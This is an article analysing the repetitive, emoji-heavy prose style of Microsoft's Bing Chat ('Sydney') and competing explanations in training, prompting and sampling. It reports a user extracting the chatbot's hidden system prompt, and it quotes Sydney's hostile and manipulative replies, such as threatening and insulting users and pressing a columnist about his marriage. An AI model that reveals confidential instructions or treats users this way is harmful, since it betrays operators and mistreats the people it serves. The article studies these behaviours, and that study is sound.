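# Binglish: the repetitive, emoji-laden prose of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot

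## What Binglish is and where the name comes from

Binglish is a name for the prose style of Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Replies in this style repeat nearly identical sentences, begin consecutive sentences with the same words, and often end a sentence or paragraph with an emoji. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) quoted an early user's log in which the chatbot wrote, "I am perfect and superior. I am enlightened and transcendent." In a chat that Ben Thompson published in the newsletter Stratechery, it began four consecutive sentences with "I'm going to", the last of which was "I'm going to forget you, Ben. 😞"

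### Bing Chat and Sydney

Microsoft announced the chatbot on 7 February 2023 and opened it first to people on a waiting list. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had built the model. Microsoft called its version Prometheus and later confirmed it was an early form of GPT-4.

The name Sydney became public almost at once, on 8 February, when Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions. These called it Sydney and told it not to disclose the name. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago*, the company described Sydney as an old code name for a chat feature it had tested for more than a year. Users kept using the name, mainly for the chatbot's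 persona, the character the model presented in conversation.

That character became famous for hostile and emotional exchanges. After a student named Marvin von Hagen posted the hidden rules on Twitter, Bing Chat called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". In a two-hour conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it said it loved him and insisted that he did not love his spouse. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) concluded that the system was "not ready for human contact". Microsoft soon restricted the chats, as Fortune (2023) reported on 17 February. The company limited sessions to five turns at first, raising the limit to 30 over the following months, and made the chatbot end the conversation when users asked about its feelings.

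Microsoft had by then offered its own explanation. In a blog post quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*, it acknowledged that Bing "can become repetitive" in sessions of 15 or more questions. "Repetitive" could equally mean that Bing repeated whole answers or that it built sentences on one pattern, but the remark shows that Microsoft had noticed repetition and did not attribute all of it to users' selective screenshots.

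### How developers make a chatbot

Proposed explanations for the style place its cause at different points in the making of a chatbot. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It can write a plausible second half for a news article, and it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example texts, such as dialogues between a user and a courteous assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would be rated highly. RLHF rewards whatever the raters prefer, which may include habits that nobody wrote into an example.

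The system prompt and the sampling temperature also affect a reply at the moment of use. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the user does not normally see. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, compares this to improvised theatre, with the chatbot extending a premise that Microsoft had partly supplied before Roose typed anything. The sampling temperature affects how the software chooses each word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software then draws one. A low temperature favours the most probable words and makes the text more predictable, while a high temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be drawn.

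### The features of the style

The easiest feature to spot is anaphora, the practice of beginning successive sentences or clauses with the same words. Thompson had persuaded the chatbot to imagine an opposite of itself, which it named Venom, and asked what Venom might know about Kevin Liu. Three sentences in a row began "Maybe Venom would say that Kevin". Each then ran into a list with a repetition of its own: the second, for instance, continued "has no friends, or no skills, or no future". Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), who bring linguistic anthropology to bear on language models, found the same device in Roose's conversation, where sentences open with "Please don't pretend". (They take the model to be GPT-3, which Microsoft's later confirmation contradicts, but their account of the wording does not depend on it.)

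Anaphora is an old device that speechwriters use constantly, but Bing Chat's version looks odd because so much of each sentence stays fixed. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI, described "a peculiar way of repeating itself" and wrote the pattern out as "[repeated preface][small variation]", over and over. Thompson's last exchange fits the formula closely. The chatbot wrote "I don't think you are a good person", and the sentences before and after it kept the first five words and changed only the complaint. A human editor would have combined the three complaints into one sentence. Jones and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a fixed frame and a changing focus.

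Sydney also sometimes repeated whole sentences from one reply to the next. In one conversation in Stratechery, three replies contain the same sentence about the chatbot's rules, which begins "They are confidential and permanent, and I cannot change them". The pair of adjectives comes from the leaked system prompt, part of which Willison reproduced. It directs Sydney to decline requests to reveal or change its rules "as they are confidential and permanent".

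Another LessWrong comment mentions "all the 'X because Y. Y because Z.' output", meaning chains in which the reason given in one sentence becomes the claim that the next sentence justifies. There is less evidence that these chains are typical of Binglish than there is for the repeated frames. The closest fragment in the Roose conversation is "This is normal for me, because", which is only a single link. Thompson's transcripts also contain single links, such as "because I always have rules and guidelines", after which the reply describes the rules rather than giving a reason for having them. The commenter may well have seen fuller examples.

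Emojis, by contrast, appear throughout the February transcripts. Jones and colleagues found them at the ends of sentences in virtually every turn of the Roose conversation. In Thompson's conversation, they tend to close a paragraph and match its mood: 😊 after a courteous refusal, 🙁 after a paragraph on Venom's malice, 😞 after a farewell. At one point the chatbot replayed a dialogue between Sydney and Venom in which every Sydney sentence ended in 😊 and every Venom sentence in 😈. The dialogue continued for about 50 lines before the text vanished from the screen.

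The chatbot did not use emojis in every answer, however. In the conversation about von Hagen, the first six replies have none. The seventh, which came after Thompson asked the chatbot to repeat an answer it had erased, ends in 😊, and so do the next four. One conversation is not enough to tell whether the emojis appeared because the chat had grown long or because it had become more personal.

### A log from November 2022

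The most useful example for analysis predates the chatbot's public release. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India with the account name Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called "Sidney" and pasted in its replies. The post drew little notice until the following February. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, found it, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus then wrote about it.

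One reply in the log contains three consecutive sentences on the subject of feedback. Set side by side, they separate neatly into what repeats and what varies:

| Part of the sentence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (repeats) | I do not | I do not | I do not |
| Verbs (vary) | need or want | care or respect | learn or change from |
| Ending (repeats) | your feedback | your feedback | your feedback |

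Even the variation is regular, as a pair of verbs joined by "or" fills the gap each time. The pairs do not always fit. The second sentence uses "respect" and "care" but omits the "about" that "care" needs, as though keeping the frame intact mattered more than the grammar. Pairs also appear outside the frame, as when the reply opens by calling the user "either ignorant or stubborn". After the three sentences on feedback, it moves to a new frame, "I am", filled first with "perfect and superior" and then with "enlightened and transcendent". Its last sentence, "I am beyond your feedback", combines the opening of the second frame with the ending of the first.

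The same thing happens on a larger scale between replies, which follow one template with near-synonyms swapped in. When the user asked to speak to its creator, the chatbot called this "a futile attempt" and the user "either desperate or delusional". When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot called this "a useless action" and the user "either foolish or hopeless". One reply closes with "It's over and I need to transcend", the other with "It's finished and I need to ascend".

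The log calls for some caution because it is text that a user pasted into a forum. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy survives. When Fortune (2023) asked Microsoft about the exchange for a report published on 24 February, the company did not comment on it. It pointed instead to a blog post by Jordi Ribas, a corporate vice president, who wrote that very long chats could produce answers "in a tone that we did not intend". The log's date is the best argument for its authenticity, because in November 2022 a hoaxer had no famous Sydney transcripts to imitate, yet the replies have the sentence frames that users would find in February 2023. The date does not establish which model wrote them, since Microsoft had tested the chat feature on a succession of models.

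The quoted passages from the log also contain no emojis. If neither the user nor the forum software removed any, then the chatbot could repeat itself without using emojis, and the two habits may have different causes.

### Style and hostility

The style also appears in many civil replies in Thompson's transcripts, which suggests that it is not a by-product of the persona's temper, even though the best-known samples are insults and declarations of love. In one refusal, the chatbot paired "I do not want to do harm" with "I also do not want to be harmed" and ended with a smiling emoji. Another reads, in part, "I hope you understand. Please ask me something else. 😊", and the next reply closes with the same request and emoji. The Venom paragraph has a harsher subject, but the chatbot was answering a hypothetical question and went on to say that such remarks would not be nice.

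Bing Chat could also be hostile without using this style. The line that von Hagen made famous, "My rules are more important than not harming you", repeats no phrase and contains no emoji, although it is only one sentence from a longer reply. The hostility and the style may still have had a common cause in training, but explaining why Bing Chat threatened people does not by itself explain why it wrote "I do not" three times in a row, or the reverse.

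These judgments rest on transcripts that people saved because they were striking. The transcripts are enough to establish that the patterns occurred in more than one user's chats and in more than one mood, but they can't be used to estimate how often the patterns appeared in Bing Chat's ordinary answers, such as those about recipes or train times.

### The word

People described the style well before the first dated use of its name. The earliest confirmed use of "Binglish" is in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), a paper by Milička and Bednářová of Charles University in Prague. The paper accompanies a collection of stories by newer models, some written in Sydney's persona. Milička and Bednářová put the word in quotation marks and list "the repetition of nearly identical phrases", or parallelism, as one of the style's "typical features". They also give the Latin term *parallelismus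 membrorum*, which biblical scholars use for verses whose halves mirror each other. Their classic example is the log of November 2022, which their bibliography lists under 2024 because they consulted it that year.

Milička and Bednářová do not define "Binglish" or credit anyone with the word. They call parallelism one feature among several, which implies that the term covers more, but they do not list the others and say that they are not attempting a full stylistic analysis. The emojis and the chains of reasons come from other people's descriptions of the same chatbot. The quotation marks around the word could mean that it was already in circulation among people who follow Sydney, or that it had just been made up. It looks like a blend of "Bing" and "English", on the model of "Spanglish".

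No dated source yet supports crediting Gwern, janus or anyone else in the communities that discussed Sydney most closely, or elsewhere, with coining the word. The LessWrong commenters who described the repeated prefaces did not name the pattern. The pseudonymous writer janus, who posts as repligate, was commenting on Sydney by 14 February 2023, but the posts that Stratechery quoted discuss the "archetype" the persona had settled on, not the shape of its sentences. Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, who argued early on that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, maintains a long list of links about the chatbot. *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* does not contain the word, but it gives mostly titles, and the linked texts could still contain it. An earlier use may also survive in social media posts or private chat servers, which search engines cover poorly.

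## The view that the style came from skipping reinforcement learning

The best-known explanation of Binglish is that Microsoft skipped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that would have removed it. Gwern Branwen argued this in a LessWrong comment in February 2023. Willison linked to the comment and wrote that it matched some of his own suspicions. In an essay republished by Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus relayed a similar idea from the Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan, who thought Bing Chat might be a new model, possibly GPT-4, without guardrails.

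Gwern wanted to know why Sydney behaved so differently from ChatGPT, and the prose was only one of the differences. The part of the argument that concerns repetition has four steps:

1. Sydney was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had fine-tuned in haste on sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF.
2. Base models are prone to repetition, and training on sample dialogues leaves that tendency in place.
3. Human raters dislike repetitive answers and mark them down, so RLHF removes the tendency.
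4. Sydney repeated itself, and ChatGPT, which had been through RLHF, did not.

Gwern inferred that the work was rushed because only ten weeks separated the release of ChatGPT from the launch of Bing Chat. RLHF requires many human ratings and a second model trained to predict them, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs little more than a file of good examples. Gwern thought that engineers with a deadline would choose the easier method, and that OpenAI would not have shared "the crown jewels of years of user feedback". Gwern conceded that Microsoft may have had about six months, since its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described seeing the model in the summer of 2022. Even that seemed short for work on which OpenAI and DeepMind had spent more than six years.

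The contrast with ChatGPT rests on impressions. Gwern wrote that such verbal tics "basically don't appear in the RLHF models at all", but nobody in the discussion counted them. Gwern had not used Bing Chat and was judging from other people's screenshots. The two chatbots also had different underlying models, system prompts and possibly sampling settings, any of which could affect the prose. Gwern found some further support for the view in their poetry. ChatGPT generally refused to write poems without rhyme, while Sydney would attempt them and wrote more varied rhymed verse. But a user told Microsoft's head of search, Mikhail Parakhin, that when asked for a joke, Bing suffered "severe mode collapse", a loss of variety that usually sets in during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning can also cause mode collapse, so this doesn't show whether Microsoft used RLHF.

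### How a repetition trap works

A language model's predictions depend partly on the words it has just written, so an accidental repetition affects what it is likely to write next. In another LessWrong exchange, a commenter explained to Gwern how this could turn into a loop, now often called a repetition trap. Ordinary prose rarely repeats itself, so the model at first gives repetition a low probability. After an "initial misstep", the text looks slightly more like the rare kind that does repeat, and the probability of repetition rises. Each further repetition raises it again and makes every other continuation less likely.

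The following invented numbers illustrate how quickly the effect builds up. Suppose a model has written two sentences with the same opening, and the chance of a third is 0.6. If the third appears, the chance of a fourth is 0.8, and if the fourth appears, the chance of a fifth is 0.9. The chance of a run of five is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432, or about 43%. If training halves each of the three chances, the product falls to 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.054, or about 5%, which is one-eighth of the original. Raters could therefore produce a chatbot that rarely writes five such sentences in a row without eliminating anaphora.

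Binglish only partly fits this mechanism. In the classic trap, a model repeats the same words without stopping. Sydney changed part of each sentence and usually moved on after three or four, as in the log from November 2022, when the repetition in a trap should have been getting stronger. GPT-4 may have been good enough at ordinary prose to escape a loop that a weaker model would have stayed in. It may also have learned anaphora as a rhetorical device, which doesn't require a loop. The long dialogue between Sydney and Venom looks more like a trap, and so does the repetition that Microsoft noticed in long sessions, because a long transcript gives the model more text to copy.

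Gwern did not think the trap was well understood, either. If better predictions prevented the first misstep, larger models should escape the trap, but they did not seem to. Gwern had also looked at hundreds of samples from an image model that also predicts its output piece by piece, and had never seen one get stuck. The claim that base models repeat themselves rests on long experience with them rather than on a settled theory of the cause.

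### Why good examples might not be enough

Microsoft's sample dialogues presumably contained no loops, but Gwern argued that a model trained to imitate them could still fall into one. Through imitation, a model learns what to write when the conversation so far resembles the examples. In use, however, the model has written half of the conversation itself. One odd sentence takes it slightly outside what the examples covered, which makes the next sentence more likely to be odd too, and the errors accumulate. For example, a model trained on polite dialogues about recipes has never seen an assistant write "I'm going to" three times in a row and then recover, so it hasn't learned how to stop.

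Gwern called this the "DAgger problem", after an algorithm that reduces it by asking an expert what to do in the situations the learner's own mistakes have led to. RLHF can have a similar effect. The model writes its own replies during training, so if it begins to loop, the loop itself gets a low score. Gwern thought this was why ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after a strange turn, while Sydney became stranger.

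Some of Parakhin's own remarks are consistent with this view. He explained on Twitter that in long conversations the model lost track of who had written what, because of a fault in how the software tagged the speakers. As a result, "it is just continuing the pattern", so an argument would probably continue once it had begun. Sometimes the model even predicted the user's next message instead of replying. A base model continues a transcript in this way, although faulty tags might also confuse a model that had been through RLHF.

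The two methods also differ less in practice than in principle. Developers can write examples in which an assistant recovers from a bad start, and RLHF gives a model little practice with long conversations if the raters see only short ones. Parakhin wrote that most people used Bing Chat for one to three turns and that the team had only recently discovered the drift in long chats.

### The emojis

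Gwern attributed Sydney's emojis to the dialogues on which Microsoft had fine-tuned the model. Skipping RLHF would not explain them. Microsoft had been building chatbots for years, and the most successful was Xiaoice, which young people in China used heavily for small talk. Parakhin said that Sydney had developed through "gradual iterations", starting with an older language model called Turing-Megatron and ending with OpenAI's. Gwern inferred that the team had replaced the old model with the new one and trained the new one on existing data, including casual chat from Microsoft's own bots and from Twitter.

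Such data would be full of emojis, and developers would have a reason to keep them. The 😞 at the end of a message labels its mood, so developers don't have to pay someone to mark it as sad. A model trained on many such messages learns which emojis go with which kinds of text, and developers can then use emojis to steer its tone. Gwern thought the bickering and flirting came from the same data, but later attributed Sydney's stubbornness to the base model instead.

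Sydney's habit of matching its emoji to the mood of a paragraph fits this idea, but people do the same in text messages, so a model could have learned it from almost any collection of chat. Microsoft has not published the fine-tuning data. Gwern was confident that it contained billions of items of small talk, but he was guessing from the company's history.

Two older samples also fit poorly with the idea that the emojis came from data Microsoft had owned for years. Earlier versions of the chatbot should then have used emojis too, but the quoted passages of the November 2022 log contain none. Gwern also found that dialogues from a Bing assistant that the press had described in 2021 were short, bland and nothing like Sydney. Neither sample rules the idea out, since the log may not preserve every emoji and the 2021 assistant may have been a separate project.

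### Evidence about Microsoft's training

Gwern counted Sydney's repetition among the signs that it was close to a base model. Explaining that repetition by the lack of RLHF is therefore circular unless there is separate evidence about how Microsoft trained the model. Gwern collected several pieces of such evidence over the following months.

The most detailed account of the safety work came from Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering team for responsible AI, in the presentation that launched the new Bing. Bird said that Microsoft was working with OpenAI "to improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". The team had also built a simulator in which the model played a hostile user and held thousands of conversations with Bing. To grade the conversations, the team rewrote guidelines meant for expert linguists as instructions for the model, and revised these until the model's labels largely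 agreed with the experts'. Bird spoke for about 1,100 words without mentioning RLHF. Gwern considered the omission significant because RLHF would have been the hardest part of the work.

Bird's use of "fine-tuning" is weaker evidence than it seems. Gwern used the term to mean supervised training, but other commenters pointed out that OpenAI and many practitioners also use it for RLHF. Bird also said that OpenAI was a partner in this fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI kept its methods to itself. Gwern also argued from the simulator that a model with ChatGPT's training would not have played a hostile user so readily. However, Microsoft may have used different versions of the model to ask the questions and to answer them.

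Bird's account is more useful for explaining how the style could have survived until launch. The team was looking for harms, such as help with planning an attack. As Gwern noted, there is "nothing obviously 'bad' about using a lot of emoji" or about repetitive text, so a reply written entirely in Binglish could have passed every check.

Parakhin did mention RLHF, but a few weeks after the launch. Microsoft had just given users a choice of chat modes, such as Creative and Precise. When someone asked what switching modes changed, Parakhin's reply of 1 March 2023, quoted by OnMSFT, included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among the changes. Gwern took this to mean that some models had only been fine-tuned while others had also had RLHF, and that the RLHF was new. The phrase could equally describe models that had all received both, in different forms.

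On either reading, Microsoft was using RLHF in some version of Bing by 1 March, three weeks after the launch. If RLHF takes as long as Gwern argued, Microsoft is very unlikely to have started from scratch in February. Gwern answered that OpenAI had had time to send Microsoft repaired models. It is at least as plausible that some of the RLHF work had begun before the launch.

In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow its integration of GPT-4 into Bing. *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarised the story. According to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, OpenAI warned that it was risky to release a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 "that hadn't been given more training", and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre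 answers would take time. Gwern called this "further proof" that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The report is good evidence that OpenAI considered the model unfinished, but "more training" could mean a first round of RLHF, a longer one, or something else, and "more" implies that the model had already had some training.

### What Microsoft confirmed

An edit near the top of Gwern's comment reads "I was right", and adds that Sydney's being "a non-RLHFed GPT-4 has now been confirmed". The edit refers readers to a later passage, which rests on Microsoft's announcement of March 2023. On the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had tried "an early version of this powerful model". GeekWire and Fortune (2023) both quoted the post. The sentence settles which family of models Bing Chat used, at least for most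 of its answers. (Parakhin had said that the system fell back on a cheaper model where it could, and in August 2023, according to The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes*, one of the three modes still mixed GPT-4 with others.)

Gwern deserves credit for the part of the prediction that said Sydney was a GPT-4. This was far from obvious in February, when another commenter thought GPT-3.5 more likely and an anonymous source told Gwern that the model was not GPT-4. But Mehdi's post does not mention RLHF. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released that day had been through RLHF, so we can't tell whether Sydney had too just from knowing that it was a GPT-4.

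Gwern based this inference on the word "early". OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months refining it, while Microsoft had received its copy that summer. Gwern concluded that Microsoft had a snapshot from partway through, "perhaps before any RLHF training at all". That is reasonable, but "perhaps" is more accurate than the "confirmed" at the top of the comment. Microsoft could have trained its copy further or received newer ones before February, and an "early version" might only have had less RLHF than the final product.

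Most of the remaining case depends on what Microsoft's staff left out, and companies leave things out for many reasons. For example, Microsoft ran Bing Chat on GPT-4 for five weeks without confirming it. Windows Central's *GPT-4 was just announced* suggested that this was because OpenAI was not ready to announce the model. Anyone who treated that silence as evidence would have wrongly concluded that Bing did not use GPT-4.

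One published account mentions RLHF by name, and it contradicts Gwern. In a *New Yorker* article from late 2023, Charles Duhigg wrote that Microsoft had used the technique on its version of GPT-4 after early tests produced alarming results. Hundreds of workers asked the model questions and chose the better of two answers, and the model learned from hundreds of thousands of these choices. Gwern did not know how to reconcile this with Sydney's behaviour, but suggested two possible explanations. Duhigg's sources at Microsoft might have blurred the order of events, and the RLHF came after the February launch, or Microsoft might have done it beforehand, but so badly that nobody noticed. Gwern thought the first more likely. Duhigg's passage doesn't date the work, so it doesn't settle the question, but it is more direct evidence than any for Gwern's view.

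Gwern's explanation of the style could be right even if Duhigg's order of events is correct. It requires only that the raters had not trained the repetition away. Duhigg's examples concern delicate questions, such as how to talk to a twelve-year-old about condoms, where a rater would be looking for caution rather than good prose. If both answers began every sentence in the same way, choosing between them would teach the model nothing about repetition. This version of the argument fits the published accounts better than the claim that Microsoft skipped RLHF altogether, but it is harder to test because it would fit almost any training history that left the repetition in place.

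## The views that blame reward training, the prompt or the settings

If Duhigg's account is right, Microsoft did use RLHF, and the training may have created the style instead of failing to remove it. Soon after the launch, a LessWrong commenter listed possible explanations for Bing Chat's aggression, including several versions of this idea. Most of them could also explain its writing style.

One view was that Microsoft had given its raters unusual instructions or hired unusual raters. Raters who liked a lively, emotional chatbot would have pushed the model towards emojis and emphasis. Another view was that Sydney's odd persona was bad luck, since small accidents early in RLHF can affect the final model. Both ideas are hard to test, because Microsoft has not published its instructions to raters and bad luck is compatible with any result.

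The list also suggested that Microsoft had compressed a large model into a smaller one to save money. Later research makes this more plausible as a cause of repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning. When the software always took the most probable word, a small model trained on a larger one's output got stuck in loops in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the larger model. However, there is no evidence that Microsoft compressed the model behind Bing Chat in this way.

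### Over-optimisation

The commenter later added that the model might be over-optimised, because its personality resembled that of other over-optimised models. RLHF uses a reward model to predict people's ratings, but its predictions are imperfect, so some answers score higher than they deserve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the point beyond which raising the predicted reward lowers the true one. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a separate "gold" reward model in place of the true objective.

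This can make a model settle on a few phrasings, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers that open with a reassurance, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that opening by 1.1. If the odds start even, they reach about 2.6 to 1 after 10 rounds and 117 to 1 after 50. The model then uses the opening more than 99% of the time, even though the difference in scores was always small.

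In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post from November 2022, janus collected two examples of over-optimised models. One was an OpenAI model trained to summarise posts, which forced almost everything into one template, including misspellings such as "postponees". Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, described the other. Researchers there had accidentally over-optimised a model for positive sentiment, and its stories all ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case, the model broke off its story and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

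Repetition therefore does not prove that Microsoft skipped RLHF. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* also describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of RLHF and similar methods. But these examples are of similarity between answers, whereas Binglish is most distinctive for its repetition within an answer. Over-optimisation fits the November 2022 log best where two replies follow the same template with near-synonyms swapped in. It doesn't explain as well why Sydney used "I do not" three times in one paragraph and then switched to "I am". The commenter who described the repeated prefaces also thought they looked "a bit different from the degeneracies we see in other RLHF models", and wondered whether Bing Chat had an unusual design that looked up text as it wrote.

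### A mistaken diagnosis

janus's post is also a warning about guessing how a company trained a model from the way the model writes. Its main subject was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose answers varied very little. Asked whether bugs were real, it nearly always replied that there was no one answer. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it often chose 97. The post was originally called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF".

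Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus apologised for spreading the error and recalled discussing the model's habits with dozens of people over several months, none of whom had corrected the mistake. A commenter explained that OpenAI had used FeedME, a supervised method that trains a model to imitate human-written examples and outputs from other models that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that those outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits.

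In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported that a later model trained with RLHF did not share the fixation on 97. One reader objected that the test measured variety only in the next word. A model can vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding. The same reader had found the RLHF model's poems much more alike than those of text-davinci-002.

janus also observed that text-davinci-002, when the text allowed it, would often repeat an earlier passage word for word or "as a Mad-Libs-esque template", meaning a fixed sentence with blanks to fill in. janus thought that the base model's bias towards repetition was sometimes worse in text-davinci-002. Sydney's sentences look much like filled-in templates. Gwern argued that supervised training had left the base model's repetition in place, but janus's observation suggests that such training could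 also have strengthened it.

### Training on emojis or on reasoning

The emojis might have caused the rest of the style. A LessWrong commenter suggested that Microsoft had trained the model "to use emojis all the time", so that it imitated the kind of writer who does. A language model learns which features of text occur together, so if people who put an emoji after every paragraph also tend to gush and repeat themselves, training a model to use emojis could bring out those habits too. This reverses Gwern's account, in which the emojis came from casual chat data.

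The idea would explain why the February transcripts read like messages from an excitable friend. The main evidence against it is the November 2022 log, where the quoted passages are full of repeated frames but have no emojis. The commenter offered the idea only as an example of how simple the cause might be, and did not show that heavy emoji users write in repeated frames.

Another comment blamed the "X because Y. Y because Z." chains on crude training or prompting for step-by-step reasoning. Developers often get better answers from a model by having it write out intermediate steps. If the examples always state a reason and then justify it, the model may use the same form where nobody needs an argument, such as in a refusal. Pipis and colleagues found that such training can encourage repetition. On a mathematics problem, one of their models kept restating a fact it had already established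 and never moved on.

That model dates from 2025, however, and its chains of reasoning were far longer than Bing Chat's replies. Few examples of the chains in Sydney's prose survive, and no one at Microsoft is known to have described such training. A general tendency to copy recent words could produce the same pattern, since the second sentence begins with the words that ended the first.

### The system prompt

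Sydney may also have picked up the pattern from its instructions. In the excerpt of the leaked prompt that Willison published, the first five sentences all begin with "Sydney", and two of them begin with "Sydney does not". The prompt came at the start of every conversation, so a model that continues patterns in its input could have continued this one. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the "fairly repetitive format" of the prompt had made the replies repetitive.

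The best evidence that the prompt shaped Sydney's prose is the phrase "confidential and permanent", which Sydney took from the prompt and used even where "permanent" made little sense. Sydney may have copied the prompt's sentence structure too. The published excerpts of the prompt contain no emojis, though, so it probably doesn't explain Sydney's use of them.

For a time, people disagreed about whether the leaked prompt was real. One participant in the LessWrong discussion called it fake, arguing that it mentioned abilities Sydney could not have had and that the model might have made it up. Another replied that many separate attempts had produced the same text, and that the text had changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which would not have happened if the model had been reciting something memorised in training. The first then conceded that the leaks were not entirely fake, but maintained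 that they were neither fully accurate nor complete.

Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that the rules were genuine and "part of an evolving list of controls". This confirms that Sydney had such rules, but not that every published copy is accurate. Sydney is "the conversation mode" of Bing in the copy that Milička and Bednářová used, but "the chat mode" in Willison's. Microsoft may have revised the prompt, or the model may have paraphrased it.

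The parts of the prompt missing from the leaks could matter more than these differences. According to the sceptical participant, a Microsoft manager had said that the leaks left out sample dialogues. If Sydney's lines in those dialogues were already in Binglish, they gave the model a much closer pattern to copy than a list of rules, whereas the case for blaming the prompt is weaker if the lines were plain and brief.

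The prompt alone was not enough to produce the persona. Milička and Bednářová report that it does not recreate the original Sydney on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available to researchers. Microsoft used a different version, so the prompt could still have contributed to the style in combination with that model's training.

### Long conversations

In its February 2023 blog post *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft admitted that Bing could become repetitive after 15 or more questions and gave two reasons. A very long session could "confuse the model on what questions it is answering", and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. Microsoft said that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

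The first reason matches Parakhin's remark that the model lost track of who had written what. Long chats also give the model more of its own repetition to copy. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a repetition loop to a well that deepens while something is in it. In experiments with GPT-2, a small older model, Farid tried to break loops by changing the temperature in several ways, or by deleting the repeated text and continuing from before it. These methods removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the preceding text causes the loop, whereas these methods act on how the software picks words.

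The idea that Sydney matched its users' tone explains its hostility better than its prose. An angry user might get an angry reply, but users presumably did not start three sentences in a row the same way, so the model would have had to get that habit from somewhere else. A run of repeated openings can also fit within a single reply, so it doesn't require a long chat.

Microsoft's limit of five turns per session made it possible to test whether long chats were the main cause of the repeated frames. If they were, the frames should have become much rarer after the limit, but if the cause was the training or the prompt, many should have remained. No one seems to have published counts from before and after the change.

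### Sampling settings

Milička and Bednářová offer the only explanation in an academic paper that refers to Binglish by name. They write that its parallelism "was probably caused by an incorrectly set sampling method". They do not say which setting was wrong, but a low temperature is the obvious candidate.

To apply a temperature T, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model can either repeat the last sentence's opening, with probability 0.6, or start differently, with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both numbers, giving 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31. If the same choice comes up five times, the effect is larger:

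| Temperature | Chance of one repeat | Chance of five repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 41% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model repeats the opening every time. A low temperature can thus turn a modest preference learned in training into a noticeable habit without changing the model.

Experiments on other models support the general mechanism. All the open reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. In the March 2023 post that disputed the link between RLHF and mode collapse, three of ten samples from davinci, an older base model, also became repetitive at a temperature of 0.3. One of those samples looks a little like Binglish at first, with a sentence about how the status quo "has gotten us to where we are today" and then another about how it "has kept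 us from where we could be", before it settles into an exact loop.

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less, but Farid found that larger models needed a higher temperature to get out of the same kind of loop. The two results are compatible if larger models enter loops less often but leave them less easily. Neither study tested GPT-4 or anything like Microsoft's version of it.

The sampling explanation is hard to confirm because Microsoft has not disclosed the settings it used in February 2023. Milička and Bednářová inferred the error from the prose, and they found similar parallelism in newer models at a temperature of 1, where the software leaves the probabilities unchanged. Sameness also has causes other than low temperature. janus found that raising text-davinci-002's temperature to 1.4 made little difference to its stock answer, while 1.9 soon turned the text into nonsense.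 Parakhin said that the later switch between chat modes was not exactly a change of temperature. That suggests Microsoft had other ways to alter the chatbot's manner, but it doesn't reveal the temperature at launch.

### Which explanations can be true together

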